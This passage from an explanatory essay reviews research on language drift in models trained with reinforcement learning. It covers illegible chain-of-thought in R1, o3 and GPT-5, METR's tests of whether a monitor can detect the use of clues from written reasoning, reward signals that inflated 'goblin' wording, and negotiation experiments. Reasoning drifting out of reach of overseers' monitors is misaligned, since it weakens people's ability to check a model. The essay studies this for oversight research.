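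Readers from other seeds were copies of the same model, trained the same way but with different random choices. For Llama and Gemma, these copies were less able to interpret each other's text after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, apparently because separate runs had drifted in different directions. This is a problem for using one trained model to check the reasoning of another.

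The printed solutions are still easy to read, and most are merely stilted. In one, John takes a dog to a groomer who charges $100, less a discount, and the Llama model writes "The total cost of the dog is $100." A Gemma solution gives Lily 100 friends instead of 50, then adds 20 to reach the right total for Lily and Amy together. A phrase like "Lily's total friends" no longer has its ordinary meaning, which looks like semantic drift. Sullivan and Koller call these examples anecdotal, and a small model may simply have made a mistake.

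### Did the new task cause the drift?

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how new the task was to each. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it kept writing further questions after its answer, and the scoring program counted only the last answer. Learning to stop would have raised its score from 20% to as much as 61%, which would account for about 70% of its total improvement. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems.

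Hard problems could also strengthen the reinforcement of odd phrases that happen to appear in a successful attempt. If only one of 64 attempts succeeds, GRPO gives every word in it a score of about +7.9, compared with about +0.8 for each successful attempt when 38 succeed. An odd phrase in the lone success is therefore reinforced nearly ten times as strongly as one in any of the 38. The model must still succeed sometimes for this to happen. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it was rewarded too rarely to change much.

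However, the comparison covers only three models and one set of problems. Qwen was also the largest of the three and had different pretraining, so size or training data could explain why it did not drift. Training one model on both familiar and unfamiliar problems would be a better test.

The choice of baseline also matters, because supervised training taught the models to copy human solutions, which probably made their reasoning more legible than before. Sullivan and Koller do not compare the trained models with the original ones on this test, so reinforcement learning may have made Llama's reasoning harder to follow or left it as unclear as it was. The readers were also very small models, with at most about 1 billion parameters, and a person might have had no trouble following the reasoning.

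### Unreadable reasoning in large models

Models far larger than these have also produced strange reasoning. Sullivan and Koller cite a report by DeepSeek that the reasoning of its model R1-Zero was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance, which fits the idea that readability trades off against performance. Bilingual people also switch languages, however, and Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether R1-Zero's switching counts as drift.

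The evidence from a related DeepSeek model, R1, is weaker than it first appeared. Jose reported in 2025 that R1 and other models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, and that removing it hurt their performance. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, running the model on a different company's servers. R1 attempted each of 100 difficult science questions three times, and GPT-4o again graded its reasoning.

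| Measure | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Scores of 7 or more (%) | 20.3 | 0 |
| Correct answers (%) | 36.6 | 40.5 |

Much of the gibberish had therefore come from how the first company ran the model. Jose agreed that faulty set-ups had contaminated the results, but still found it notable that models made some use of illegible reasoning. Researchers should check that a model is running properly before they report drift.

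This error does not explain some examples from OpenAI's models. A comment on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes the reasoning model o3 as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this was efficient, since it repeats a word, and compares it to language drift in which nothing rewards a humanlike style. Sullivan and Koller reprint text from an evaluation of GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. It includes similar fragments, such as "Ear illusions", alongside ordinary planning notes, such as "Now final code steps".

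Strange wording does not always hide what a model is doing. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models could use clues to solve a problem. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. But the monitor was checking for one particular thing and might have missed much else in the reasoning.

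More recent models may be harder to follow even when they write real sentences. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser and had more jargon than that of earlier models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and asked them to finish the task. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, the reasoning of the best-performing and most efficient models helped the weaker ones least.

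One would expect the opposite if drift were only a problem for small models. But Roytburg and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause. A strong model may also write correct, fluent text that skips steps a weak reader needs.

### Why private reasoning differs from a message

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think at length before they answer, according to its *GPT-5* documentation. The same model writes and reads this reasoning, so every update changes how it does both. In that respect, the training resembles self-play without a held-out partner. If the model starts to use "illusions" in a new sense, it can learn to read the word that way at the same time.

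Unlike private reasoning, a message has to be usable by another reader. Even a co-trained partner has separate weights, sees only what the other model sends and may be trained to maximize its own reward. Strange private reasoning therefore shows that a large pretrained model can write in unusual ways and still do well at a task, but not that two such models would come to write to each other this way.

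The distinction is weaker if a model writes both its reasoning and its messages with the same weights, because a habit that develops in one could spread to the other. Researchers could test this by training negotiators with and without private reasoning and comparing how well outsiders understand their messages.

### Goblins and jargon in answers to people

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a habit that spread through the visible answers of large models. It reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

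The prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the personality also gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other responses to the same task. During training, use of these words grew at nearly the same relative rate with or without the Nerdy prompt.

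The habit persisted in GPT-5.5, a later model that never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it had used for the model's supervised training. Supervised training can therefore preserve drift if earlier models wrote the examples. Sullivan and Koller's second theorem does not rule this out, because it limits only how far a model drifts from its examples, whatever they contain.

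People can still understand a sentence about goblins, so this is a mild change of style. Complaints about Anthropic's models are more serious. The Daily Claude (2026), an unofficial newsletter, reported in August that developers said they could not read Claude Opus 5's writing, and that Anthropic had released a more concise style the same day. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", or, in plain English, "Only owners can merge."

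In *Pairing with AI #2*, a developer complains that Opus 5 invented its own jargon and kept changing the words it used for the same thing. The developer fixed this by telling the model to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English for aircraft manuals. If an instruction is enough to restore clear prose, the model can still write plainly, and only its default style has changed.

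These complaints do not show how common the problem is or what caused it. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, but so is training on text written by other models. There is no evidence for either company that the style came from two models learning to talk to each other.

### Sellers from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* compares model sizes more directly, in a task where another model has to read the messages. The researchers trained four Gemma 4 sellers with the same method, KL coefficient and frozen buyers. The table shows the results after 104 updates at the usual learning rate. The last two columns give the share of car sales in which the seller seemed to speak as the buyer in its first message.

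| Seller | Gain in score | KL divergence from start | Buyer's voice before (%) | Buyer's voice after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | +0.001 | 0.009 | 87.5 | 66.4 |
| 4.5B | +0.023 | 0.016 | 89.1 | 86.7 |
| 12B | +0.063 | 0.022 | 46.9 | 76.6 |
| 31B | +0.078 | 0.049 | 27.3 | 14.1 |

The larger sellers moved further from their starting points than the smaller ones. Some of this change was better bargaining. For instance, at three times the learning rate, the 31-billion-parameter seller named concrete terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0% before training. It also finished in 7.3 turns on average, compared with 10.7 for the version in the table. Naming terms early makes messages more informative and requires no private code.

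The measures of wording show no clear trend with model size. The 12-billion-parameter seller came to speak as the buyer more often, while the other sellers did so less often. These counts are doubtful because the program that detected this behavior also flagged Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained for this task, in 57.8% of games. The 12-billion-parameter seller began 37.6% of its turns with the same three words, compared with 14.4% for the largest seller.

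The smallest seller produced the worst messages, with leaked code and unfilled placeholders, but only at ten times the usual learning rate. The researchers did not train the other sizes at that rate, so the cause may be the high learning rate rather than the small size. They also trained each combination of size and learning rate only once, and the two smaller sellers have a different architecture from the two larger ones.

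It is also unclear how much the buyers relied on the sellers' prose, because the buyers could see a running list of the terms on offer. An early version of the test accidentally hid the prose from the buyers. The researchers fixed this and several other faults at the same time, which changed scores by up to about 0.4, so the effect of the prose alone is unknown. Repeating the test with only the prose hidden would isolate that effect.

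### Size, new tasks and length of training

Model size seems to affect the form of drift more than whether it happens. The clearest cases of broken text in conversation, such as the random tokens in Among Us and the code in the smallest seller's messages, come from small models. Large models more often write dense or mannered prose.

Large negotiators may have stayed readable because the task required little that was new to them. Before reinforcement learning, the two largest Gemma sellers closed essentially every deal, so training mostly had to improve their offers. GPT-3.5 is a partial counterexample, because its copies rarely reached a deal at first and still wrote readable English after training. But they mostly had to learn to follow the rules, which may not have required much new behavior either.

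Longer training gives a small advantage more time to build up. The largest seller's divergence at the usual learning rate rose from 0.027 after 56 updates to 0.049 after 104. Judging by the goblins, the training of earlier models should count too, since a habit can pass from one model to the next through training data. But drift does not always require a long run. Sullivan and Koller went through their maths problems at most twice, and the reasoning of Llama and Gemma was already less legible than after supervised training.

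To separate these causes, researchers could co-train models of several sizes from one family, choosing tasks so that every model starts with the same success rate. They could then test whether people understand the messages at several points in a long training run. If only the small models drifted, size itself would matter. If all the models drifted at similar rates, the apparent stability of large models would mostly be due to easy tasks and short experiments.
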